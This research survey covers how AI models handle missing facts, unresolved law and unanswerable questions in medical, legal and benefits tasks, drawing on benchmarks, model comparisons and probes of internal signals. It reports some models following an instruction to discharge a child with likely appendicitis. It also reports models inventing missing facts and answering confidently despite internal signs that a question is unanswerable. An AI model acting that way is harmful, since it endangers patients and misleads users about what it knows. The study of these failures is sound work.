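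| Model | Ordinary, baseline | Ordinary, cautionary | Adversarial, baseline | Adversarial, cautionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 16% | 74% | 54% |
| Grok 3 | 24% | 16% | 90% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25% | 19% | 59% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 28% | 77% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45% | 38% | 91% | 82% |

The cautionary prompt helped every model without making them noticeably more hesitant. When the user had given enough context, models asked for clarification or escalated in an average of 3.5% of cases under both prompts.

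Some of the adversarial queries don't test whether models notice missing facts. One describes a five-year-old with fever, sharp pain in the lower right abdomen and three physical signs of appendicitis, then tells the model to write discharge notes with oral antibiotics and a follow-up in the morning. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 followed the plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. The query contains all the facts a doctor needs to object, so these two models failed by following a dangerous instruction.

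Handler and colleagues attribute all their results, including those from the altered exam questions, to a single tendency to answer too readily, but the models' rankings fit this explanation poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 picked wrong options most often when the right one was missing, but it did best on the adversarial queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exam questions and second worst on the ordinary conversations. A model's score on one kind of test is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

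These results also depend on LLM judges. The main figures are based on judgments by GPT-5.4, which was one of the five models tested and got the best score on the ordinary conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, also tested, was the second judge. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.685, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Handler and colleagues call this "strong", while Afrasyab calls a similar figure of 0.65 "only moderate". GPT-5.4 didn't always rank itself first, since it gave Claude the best result on the adversarial queries.

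### Questions that reward asking for more

An exam can also list "seek more information" as an ordinary option. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 questions in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer, and 53 of them have such an option. In one, a lethargic patient with no brain has an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. GPT-4o answered that the patient might have bleeding in the skull. The correct answer was to ask for more history, because the EEG of someone without a brain can't be normal and the lethargy might not be new.

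Five physicians averaged 66% on the whole exam. DeepSeek-R1 was the best model with 52%, and OpenAI's o1 got 48%. These scores are little help in judging whether the models notice missing facts, because Kim and colleagues report only overall accuracy. They don't say how often asking for more information was the right answer or how the models did on those questions. The exam also has questions that test common sense, and on one of these o1 claimed that a cuff can measure blood pressure on the forehead. The models date from around the end of 2024.

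### Cases that arrive in stages

A doctor with incomplete information usually lists the possible diseases, called a differential diagnosis, and orders tests to narrow the list. Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on this process using 29 published cases in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026). Each case moved from the differential to tests, a final diagnosis and treatment, and included select-all-that-apply questions. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, says that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information. However, failure rates on the differential often exceeded 80%.

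Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that all the models failed to produce an "appropriate" differential more than 80% of the time, but the study counted any answer that wasn't completely right as a failure. A list missing one disease therefore failed along with a useless one. On the study's accuracy measure, which gives partial credit, the models scored only about 21 points lower on the differential than on the final diagnosis.

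Rao and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models settle on a single answer too early. But their study measures diagnosis, not abstention. The early questions had right answers, and a model could fail one by listing too many diseases or too few. The researchers also left reasoning settings off and didn't compare the models with doctors, who might find the early stages harder too.

None of these staged cases let the model ask the patient anything. *MediQ*, a benchmark from 2024, allowed questions, and *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites *MediQ*'s finding that models told to ask follow-up questions became worse at diagnosis. To ask well, a model must recognize that something is missing and work out which fact would settle the case. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) treats this as a separate skill from obtaining the fact. It has to come first, because a model that can't tell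 what is missing won't ask for it or order the right test.

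## Do models notice when the right authority or a deciding fact is missing in law?

To answer a client's question, a lawyer needs the facts and an authority, meaning a statute or court decision that supports the legal point. The lawyer has to search further for a missing authority and ask the client for a missing fact. Researchers have tested models on both problems, mostly in 2026.

### A holding that isn't on the list

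The largest test of missing authority is Demir's version of CaseHOLD, the benchmark in which a model picks the holding that a judge gave for a cited case. Demir gave all 5,314 test questions a sixth option, which is correct when none of the listed holdings is the one the passage cites the case for. In 1,670 questions, Demir also replaced the right holding with the most similarly worded holding from another case.

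In one altered question, a court cites *In re Bernal* when refusing to introduce a remedy at a late stage, even though the remedy looks better for the appellant in hindsight. Under the holding that replaces the correct one, there is no good reason to treat a claim raised too late differently from a remedy pursued too late. The other holdings concern matters such as prison conditions and suppressing evidence. All six ordinary language models chose the replacement. Three of the four decision models, which return a probability for each option, correctly chose "none".

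The replacement is tempting because both it and the passage are about remedies that come too late. A lawyer who had never read *In re Bernal* might choose it too. Demir doesn't describe having lawyers check the altered questions, so it is unclear how often a careful reader could tell from the passage that the right holding was missing.

The table shows each model's accuracy on the original five-option questions, followed by its two error rates on the version with a "none" option.

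| Model | Type | Original accuracy | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | language | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | language | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
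| Mistral Small | language | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | language | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | language | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | language | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev picked a wrong holding least often. It declined 70% of the altered questions, but also 26% of the intact ones, which still listed the right holding. Gemini 3.8 Flash was better at distinguishing the two kinds of question, declining 62% of the altered ones and 4% of the intact ones.

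Users can make a decision model more or less cautious by choosing how high the probability of "none" must be before the system declines. With its own answers, pplx-decider caught 43.5% of the altered questions. When Demir lowered the threshold until pplx-decider declined as many intact questions as Gemini did, it caught 57.7%, close to Gemini's 62.2%. Much of pplx-decider's high wrong-pick rate therefore came from its original threshold. pplx-decider also cost about one cent per thousand questions, compared with 66 cents for Gemini.

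In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir asked an ordinary language model, GPT-6 Luna, to state its confidence with each answer. It picked a holding on 60% of the questions that listed no correct one, with an average confidence of 91% in those picks.

The language models ran at their lowest reasoning setting above none, except GPT-4o mini, which ran without reasoning, so some might do better with more reasoning.

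### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Demir also used decision models to check the language models' answers. Under the agreement rule, the system accepts an answer only if both models choose the same option, and sends every other question to a person. On the *In re Bernal* question, pairing Gemini with any of the three decision models that chose "none" would have sent the question to a lawyer. Pairing Gemini with another language model would not have helped, because all six made the same mistake.

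Demir paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with pplx-decider and reported the results on 3,720 of the questions, a mix of intact and altered ones.

| Outcome, as a share of all questions | Gemini alone | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary review | 3.0% | 12.7% |

A wrong citation here is any wrong holding that the system accepts, whether or not the right one was listed. An unnecessary review happens when a question goes to a person even though the right holding was listed.

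The rule halved the wrong citations but lost some right holdings that Gemini had found. The number of correct answers seems to have barely fallen because Demir's scoring counts sending a question to a person as correct when the right holding is missing, and the rule gained correct outcomes this way. Gemini alone gave the right holding on about 59% of all questions. Under the rule, this share was at most about 56%, because about 69% of the questions listed the right holding and 12.7% of all questions were sent to review unnecessarily.

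The share of accepted holdings that are wrong may be more useful to a lawyer. By the same arithmetic, that share was nearly one in four for Gemini alone and still at least one in seven under the rule. Demir removed the right holding from 31% of the questions, so both shares would be lower in a search that misses the right case less often.

A cheaper pair, GLM 5.3 Flash checked by pplx-decider, gave wrong citations on 12.8% of questions, fewer than Gemini alone, for about a ninth of the cost. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary lookup.

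### Training a small model to decline

Many law firms can't send client material to outside services, so Demir tested whether a model small enough to run on a firm's own computer could learn the task. Demir fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-8B on 10,000 CaseHOLD questions, some of which listed no correct holding. One version learned to reproduce Jev's probabilities without ever seeing the answer key, and another learned from the answer key.

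| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.504 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.025 |
| Trained on the answer key | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.023 |
| Jev 1.14 | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.056 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B had a lower wrong-pick rate than any of the ten models in the main test, but only because it declined most questions of both kinds. Training on Jev's probabilities made it behave much like Jev, including declining too often. Training on the answer key produced a better model, with error rates close to those of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each training run took about 90 minutes on one graphics card.

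These results may not carry over to real searches, because Demir made the training and test questions in the same way. CaseHOLD's wrong options are worded like the right holding, so the right holding tends to resemble all the others in an intact list. A trained model could learn to detect when this central option is missing without understanding the passage. The good calibration might also disappear if the right holding were missing much more or less often than in training. Demir also trained each version only once.

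Replacing a holding also tests only one way the right authority can be missing. Demir notes that the authority a lawyer has found may instead be overruled, come from the wrong jurisdiction or not exist. The study covers one task in United States case law, with one prompt for each type of model.

*CALRK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Korean law, includes questions where no authority is missing. It gives the model a client's question and some statutes, then asks which further statute it needs, with "No additional legal reference" as one of the options. That option is correct on 49 of the 279 questions, where the model already has every statute it needs and would be wrong to pick another. On the others, the model has only part of the law or an unsuitable statute, and has to pick the missing one from the list.

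### Which facts does a legal question need?

People without legal training often don't know which facts matter. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026), by Vincent, Calloway and colleagues, contains 58 complete legal questions and 144 versions with important facts missing. The questions cover 24 US jurisdictions, and practicing attorneys annotated them.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model developed by the information company Thomson Reuters, describes an incomplete question about a goat that injured two farmhands. The question doesn't say which state's law applies or who owns the goat. Other incomplete questions lack up to six facts.

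*InsufficiencyBench* sorts missing facts into eight categories across three structures, called switch, gating and fatal prerequisite. On a natural reading of these names, an extended version of the goat case could contain all three:

| Structure | What the missing fact does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | changes which rule applies | which state the farm is in, since states have different rules on injuries by animals |
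| Gating | decides whether a type of claim is open at all | whether the farmhands worked for the goat's owner, since workers' compensation may then replace a lawsuit |
| Fatal prerequisite | can defeat the claim however strong the rest is | whether the deadline for suing has passed |

The researchers tested ten frontier models and scored them on whether they identified the missing facts. Recall is the share of the missing facts that a model identified, and half the models had a recall of 0.44 or less. Precision is the share of the facts it called missing that really mattered. The main score, F2, combines precision *P* and recall *R* but gives recall more weight:

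F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

Suppose a model answering the goat question asks which state the farm is in, but also asks for the goat's age, the weather and the farmhands' names. It has identified one of the two missing facts, so its recall is 0.5. Only one of its four questions was useful, so its precision is 0.25. Its F2 is therefore 0.42. If it had asked only about the state, its F2 would have been 0.56.

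None of the ten models scored above 0.46. Missed facts alone are enough to explain scores this low, since a model with a recall of 0.44 would score only 0.50 even if it never asked an irrelevant question. *InsufficiencyBench* reports that the models either hedged on every question or invented the missing facts and answered without saying so. No model both qualified its answers to incomplete questions and answered complete ones directly.

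Chen and colleagues tested their own model and its rivals on the 144 incomplete questions but not the complete ones, so their test doesn't check whether models also ask needless questions. Their published "robustness" score also covers a separate test, in which a user asks for a legal argument based on an overruled case, so it doesn't show which models are best at noticing missing facts.

### Asking the client

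*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people leave out when they describe a legal case. Sixteen students saw the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then described each case from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 87% of the key details, while the other students included 68% in messages that were nearly as long.

The researchers then gave incomplete consultations to three advanced models. In only 4% to 7% of cases did the models explicitly tell the user that facts were missing. They predicted the verdict in 34% to 41% of cases and gave generic advice in 20% to 32%. At least 19% of each model's replies fit none of these descriptions, so the 4% to 7% figure may leave out some replies that showed caution.

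For the main benchmark, Zhang and colleagues turned 432 Chinese court judgments into pairs of consultations, one complete and one missing details central to the dispute. The consultations are synthetic, but two legal experts reviewed them. The researchers prompted the models to predict the verdict if the facts were clear and to ask a question if something important was missing.

Even with this instruction, the models often failed to tell complete consultations from incomplete ones. Claude Opus 5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.72. This score averages a model's performance on the two kinds, and random guessing would give about 0.5. The prompt also led the models to ask questions too often when the consultation was already complete.

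Noticing a gap and asking a useful question were partly separate skills. LegalOne-8B, a small Chinese legal model, was better than all five general open-weight models at telling complete consultations from incomplete ones, but worse than four of them at asking useful questions. When the researchers required Claude Opus 5 to ask and gave it two chances, it asked at least one useful question in 74% of the incomplete consultations.

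The researchers had the real judgments, so they could also check whether asking questions led to better predictions. Another model played the client and used the case facts to answer the questions. The scores below measure agreement with the court's verdicts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, may ask | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
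| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

Asking questions recovered between a quarter and two fifths of what these models had lost because of the missing facts. In a further experiment, the researchers controlled whether the client's replies supplied the deciding facts. All three models predicted better than without asking when the replies supplied those facts, and worse when the replies supplied only other information. In the latter case, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.431 to 0.386. Watanabe and colleagues found something similar in medicine, where adding a relevant fact that didn't settle the case made models more likely to treat the case as complete.

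### When a gap in the evidence has legal consequences

Removing a fact from a legal case doesn't always leave the case undecided, because the law has a rule for what to do when a fact is unknown. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every part of the charge. If nothing shows that the accused meant to keep a borrowed car, a court can acquit on a theft charge without learning what the accused intended.

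Test designers have to specify what the model is supposed to decide. *PROSE* (2026) studies a bias towards guilty verdicts in models that predict judgments. It gives instructions for deleting the facts that support one necessary condition of a charge, so that the right label is that the material provided doesn't establish the charge. The instructions forbid adding a statement that the deleted fact never happened. A file that doesn't mention intent and a file that says the accused had no intent may both lead to an acquittal, but only the first is missing information.

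The wording of the question matters too. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for Canadian law, includes scenarios that lack a fact the statute requires, and its instructions tell question writers not to reveal this in the question. Their bad example asks which critical fact is missing, while their good example asks whether a minister's direction is valid and enforceable against a man called Arthur.

### Unemployment claims and a checklist of missing evidence

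Part of a government benefits official's job is to gather missing information. Workers who lose a job through no fault of their own may be eligible for unemployment insurance, but an official often has to ask the worker and the employer for details before deciding a claim.

For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labor department, which gave them access to the guide its officials use. They wrote 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law. They left one to four facts needed for a decision out of 56% of the questions, so the right answer to those was "inconclusive".

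All four systems used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Every system received the same statutes and official guidance. With a standard prompt, the systems averaged 15% accuracy on the inconclusive cases. The researchers then told three of them, in more detailed instructions, to check each legal requirement and answer "inconclusive" if a critical fact was missing.

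| System | Complete, standard | Inconclusive, standard | Complete, detailed | Inconclusive, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

With the standard prompt, all four systems scored lower overall than the 56% they would have scored by always answering "inconclusive". But that prompt called for a "clear determination" and didn't mention that a case might be impossible to decide. Some of the failures may therefore have occurred because the systems were following instructions, as in the tests where Góral and colleagues told models to answer only A or B. The large gains from the detailed instructions fit this explanation.

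The errors could still harm real applicants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68% of the inconclusive cases, although none contained a fact that disqualified the worker. Cases missing only one fact were especially hard to recognize as inconclusive. Sonnet and NotebookLM recognized 7% of these, while GPT-5.2 recognized 70% of the cases missing four facts.

Afane and colleagues conclude that stronger prompting makes models withhold decisions even in clear cases. The evidence comes mainly from GPT-5.2, whose accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. Gemini 3 lost only two points, and Sonnet improved by six. They also tested GPT-5.2 with five prompting methods that were more elaborate. When these included an instruction to look for missing information, GPT-5.2 got 84% to 96% of the inconclusive cases right but only 50% to 74% of the complete ones.

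Their own method, SPEC, makes the model write a checklist before it decides. It has three main steps after retrieving the relevant law:

1. One instance of the model lists everything the law requires for a decision.
2. A second instance compares the list with the case. It marks each requirement as satisfied, quoting the supporting passage, or as unaddressed, and judges whether each gap could change the outcome.
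3. A third instance reviews both results and can overrule them. If any critical gap remains, the system answers "inconclusive" and names the missing facts.

One of the researchers' examples shows why the second step takes judgment. A worker quit within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, and similar local jobs paid $32 to $38. Under Colorado's rules, the questions are whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected to it. Under the official guide, the adjudicator should also consider whether the cut applied to everyone or only to this worker, but the case doesn't include that fact. The system has to determine whether the missing fact could change the outcome or whether the size of the cut is enough to settle the case.

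With Claude Sonnet 4.5, SPEC was right on 89% of both the complete and the inconclusive cases. A simpler version, in which one instance did all three steps at once, was right on 83% of the complete cases and 75% of the inconclusive ones. On the inconclusive cases, Sonnet had scored 8% with the standard prompt and 44% with detailed instructions. Most of the improvement therefore came without splitting the work among three instances, although the independent review still helped.

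Some of the earlier differences between models reappeared when SPEC ran on different underlying models. Gemini 3 still tended to decide too readily, and GPT-5.2 still tended to hold back from deciding.

Unemployment law suits this method unusually well because officials have already written down which facts each type of case requires. In many legal disputes, lawyers spend much of their effort working out what has to be proved. The researchers also removed facts cleanly from complete cases, whereas people in real files contradict each other or answer vaguely. SPEC treats contradictions as gaps if they could affect the outcome, but the researchers have not yet tested this rule on real case records.

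### When the law itself gives no answer

Sometimes a lawyer has all the facts and every relevant text, and the law still supports more than one answer. Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (2026), argue that an AI system should say so. They call the ability to do this "formal irresolution".

Their example involves three treaties on biodiversity. Researchers collect genetic material from marine life, partly in a coastal state's waters and partly beyond any state's jurisdiction, using an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge. They publish the genetic data, and a company uses it to develop a product. Someone asks who must share the benefits, and with whom.

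In this case, the newest treaty, on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, clearly requires its member states to give notice before the collection and to see that the data goes into a public repository. The community's share of the benefits is less clear. The Nagoya Protocol, an older treaty, requires people who benefit from traditional knowledge to share the benefits with the community that holds it, but it doesn't cover knowledge about resources from beyond national jurisdiction. The newer treaty covers those areas but doesn't settle how its benefit-sharing rules fit with the Protocol's rules on traditional knowledge.

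Nanda and colleagues want a system to state the notice duty plainly, present the community's claim as contested, and warn that it may have missed other provisions. Declining to answer would leave out both the notice duty, which is clear, and the reading that favors the community.

Such questions differ from the two earlier kinds in what would settle them:

| What is missing | What would settle the question | A helpful reply |
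|---|---|---|
| The right authority | finding the case or statute | "None of these. Search further." |
| A deciding fact | asking the client or gathering evidence | "Which state is the farm in?" |
| A settled rule | a decision by a court, lawmakers or the treaty's members | an account of the competing readings and who favors each |

Learning more law can reduce a model's ignorance, but it won't resolve the conflict between the treaties. Even a model with perfect knowledge of them should be very confident that the community's claim is contested and have little confidence in either reading.

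Lawyers may also disagree about whether a question is open. Each side in a dispute usually argues that the law clearly supports it, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that even hard cases generally have a right answer. A system can report that the texts conflict and no court has ruled without settling that debate, but it must first find the conflict, which is a weak point in the proposal. In an earlier experiment that Nanda and colleagues cite, four models searched 377 treaty provisions to answer 15 legal questions, and the best one found only 53% of the relevant provisions. If a system finds only one of two conflicting provisions, a contested question will look settled.

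Nanda and colleagues worked through their example by hand and didn't test whether models can recognize contested law. A benchmark for this would be harder to build than the others, because deleting a holding or a fact from a settled case doesn't make the law unsettled. Legal experts would have to find open questions and agree on which readings a good answer should include.

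## Do models know a question is unanswerable even when they answer it?

When Machcha and colleagues deleted key facts from medical questions, GPT-4.1 never abstained, but its probabilities spread over more options, an effect its answers didn't show. A model that answers an unanswerable question may therefore have missed the problem, or it may have detected the problem and answered anyway. If it detected the problem, software might be able to find signs of that inside the model, or a better prompt might get the model to report it, but neither would help if the model missed the problem.

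### What could "knowing" mean?

Researchers have looked for at least four kinds of evidence. The examples in the table use the question about the child's dose, which leaves out the child's weight.

| What the model might have | What would show it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that tracks correctness | Its right answers get higher confidence than its wrong ones | It is less sure of the doses it gets wrong |
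| An internal signal that tracks answerability | A separate program can tell intact from altered questions by reading the numbers inside the model | The numbers change in a recognizable way when the weight is missing |
| A correct reply when asked directly | It calls altered questions unanswerable and intact ones answerable | Asked whether the dose can be worked out, it replies that it needs the weight |
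| Behavior that fits | It declines altered questions and answers intact ones | It asks for the weight without a reminder |

A model can have any of these without the others. Only confidence is strictly about the model's own ability. The missing weight is a feature of the question, so a person or another model could notice it just as well.

### Predicting its own success

Much of this research builds on Kadavath and colleagues, who asked in 2022 whether models could predict their own success. They ran the none-of-the-above test and also measured two probabilities.

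P(True) is the probability a model assigns to an answer it has already written being correct. The researchers showed the model a question with its own answer and asked whether the answer was true. The largest model's P(True) helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones in trivia, arithmetic, math word problems, programming and story completion. It worked better when the prompt also included several other answers the model had given to the same question.

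P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will get a question right, estimated before it answers. The researchers had the model answer each question many times, then trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, the share of answers that were right. If the model got a trivia question right in seven tries out of ten, the target was 0.7.

Training P(IK) on trivia carried over in part to mathematics, code and stories. The score still helped identify the problems the model could solve, but it no longer matched the model's real success rate. It also rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint, although the training had used only bare questions. This is encouraging for missing-information questions, because the score might also fall when a useful fact is removed.

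Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general, in which case it would be weak evidence of what a particular model knows. To check, they compared two equally capable models trained on different data. The models were modestly better at predicting their own success than each other's, so P(IK) doesn't measure only general difficulty.

Later work has made the difficulty explanation more plausible. *LLM Metacognition*, a research summary from the company Pareto, reports that the confidence of 19 frontier models follows a shared sense of difficulty and is only weakly related to each model's performance. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions. The predictions tracked real accuracy on questions like those in the training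 data, but on other subjects they tracked only how strongly the model's probabilities favored one option. This kind of confidence would give no warning if a model picked 250 mg every time after 300 mg had been removed, because its answers would be consistent but always wrong.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a stricter test, in which a model must predict its own outputs better than an equally informed outside model can. Even a model that passes may only be working out its answer in advance and describing it, without monitoring how it decides.

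Another limitation of P(IK) is that it should be low both when the model doesn't know the answer and when there is no answer. A user therefore can't tell from a low score whether to find a better model or get missing information, such as the child's weight.

### Reasoning models on broken math problems

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five open reasoning models on math problems that had been made unsolvable, for example by deleting key information. They told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved. The models abstained on between 17% (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) and 54% (Qwen3-14B) of the problems. On a second, easier set of word problems, they abstained on 31% to 82%.

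The models failed in two ways. Some made up the missing information. In a problem about an appliance sold on television, for example, a model invented a $9.99 handling charge and used it to calculate an answer. In other cases, the model kept repeating the same doubts until it reached the 10,000-token limit without answering.

To test whether the models had noticed the defect, Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer. The models correctly answered "I don't know" on more than half of the problems on which they had run out of tokens. They also did so on a notable share of the problems with invented information, and this share was higher for larger models.

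The researchers conclude that the models err knowingly. This claim applies only to the invented answers, since a model that runs out of tokens hasn't given a wrong answer, and the evidence for it is weaker there. The models could often explain what was wrong with these problems too, but asking for an explanation revealed that the problems were unanswerable. The models also gave "I don't know" a lower probability on problems they went on to fail than on problems they correctly declined, which looks more like weak suspicion than knowledge.

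Liu and colleagues also used probes to look for an internal signal. A probe is a simple classifier, trained here to predict whether a problem can be solved, using the numbers a model computes internally. They trained the probes on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems and averaged each probe's predictions over the reasoning so far. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most classified more than 80% of the problems correctly.

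Part of that rise may occur because a reasoning model's internal numbers also reflect what it has already written. If it has just written that the problem may lack information, a probe could detect that statement, which a reader could also find in the text.

### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) avoided this problem by reading the internal numbers before the model wrote anything. It used SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes factual questions with ones that have no definite answer, such as philosophical questions. Five open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, each answered 240 or 300 of the questions.

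For each question, Wagner recorded the model's confidence, based on the probabilities of the words in its answer, and a probe's score for answerability. The table shows the averages for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where 0 is about average.

| Type of question | Answer confidence | Probe's answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, and the model was right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, and the model was wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
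| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence was about equally low for wrong answers and for answers to unanswerable questions, and higher for right answers. The probe's score separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones, and among the answerable ones it was almost the same whether the model was right or wrong. Across the five models, the AUROC for detecting unanswerable questions was 0.54 to 0.67 using confidence and 0.97 to 0.99 using the probe, where 0.5 is chance.

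The probe's training labels could have produced this pattern, since right and wrong answers to answerable questions shared a label. Wagner therefore trained another version without the wrongly answered questions, and it still grouped them with the correctly answered ones.

If confidence and answerability are distinct signals, a system should check both. Wagner built one that answered only when both were high enough. With Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 12 of the 16 correct answers in the final test, while a threshold on confidence alone, held to the same error limits, kept 5. Sixteen answers are too few to show how large the benefit is.

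### Is the probe reading the problem or the edit?

A probe will use any difference between the two groups of questions, even one unrelated to answerability. If a researcher deletes the patient's weight from a hundred questions about drug doses, each altered question has one number fewer, and a probe could get a perfect score by counting numbers. Some of the problems Liu and colleagues used were missing their final question altogether, which is even easier to detect.

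As a control, Wagner trained a classifier using only which words each SelfAware question contained, with no information from the model. It reached an AUROC of 0.87, so most of the probe's success could have come from differences in vocabulary, such as those between philosophical and trivia questions.

Another control uses questions whose defects occur naturally. CREPE collects real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false assumption. Wagner repeated the tests on 500 questions with false assumptions and 500 sound ones from the same forum. The table gives the AUROC for both datasets, with ranges across the five models.

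| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| The question's words alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

The probe was far less accurate on real questions than on SelfAware, but it still did better than the model's own reply or a classifier that saw only the question's words. A probe trained on SelfAware and tested on CREPE scored 0.65 to 0.70, so it had learned something that applied to both datasets. However, the classifier is a weak control because it ignores word order and could miss subtler cues.

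As a stricter control, Wagner also tested questions about capitals, languages and currencies that differed only in the name they asked about. Probes of the model's internal state identified the questions with unknown answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.55 for the model's output. The AUROC was still 0.96 on a subset of the capitals questions chosen to rule out the possibility that the probe had instead learned which names are famous.

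*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) describes a design that would leave very few editing cues. It uses 53 puzzles from a British linguistics competition. Each puzzle gives example sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, then asks for new translations. Majmudar and Filatova delete a single example. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), so deleting that example makes two of the questions impossible to answer from the puzzle. In other puzzles, deleting an example makes no difference because the rest contain the same information, so a probe couldn't succeed just by noticing that an example was gone.

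So far, Majmudar and Filatova have used the puzzles to test models' answers rather than probes. Three frontier models rarely abstained, although the instructions told them to when information was missing, and they often got the damaged questions right. They may have known some Pali, seen the published puzzle, or worked out a missing word from related ones. Answering a damaged question therefore doesn't show that a model ignored missing information, because it may have had enough information to answer.

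Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. Wagner reports that Slobodkin and colleagues did this in 2023 by erasing the part of the internal state that carried answerability, and that Lavi and colleagues (2026) made two open models abstain more or less often by adjusting it. These experiments are better evidence that models use the signal than any probe's accuracy. Wagner's own study didn't include such an experiment.

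### What happens when researchers ask directly?

Users have no probe, but they can ask the model to check the question. Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Without this instruction, the model challenged none of 120 CREPE questions with false assumptions. With it, the model challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of 120 questions without false assumptions, so the instruction mainly made the model more willing to object. In one case, it objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

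The results improved when the probe was used to choose which questions came with the instruction. The model then challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions. Precision, usually defined as the share of challenges that were warranted, rose from about 56% to 75%, though Wagner writes that it roughly tripled.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba could recognize ambiguous questions and whether they asked for clarification before answering them. Of the 1,000 trivia questions, 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Most models recognized about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous, but when simply asked the questions, the models nearly always answered. Even the Claude models,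 which asked for clarification most often, did so on no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made clarifying questions even rarer.

The evidence that models know when a question is ambiguous is weaker than those figures suggest, because most models also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognizing about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. Those two rates average between 53% and 59%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Answering an ambiguous question without asking for clarification can also be sensible when most people would mean the same thing by it.

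### High confidence with nothing to go on

Decision models show how a model can be confident without any basis. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the formula for Jev's confidence score *c* when there are *K* options and the most probable one has probability *p*:

*c* = (*p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

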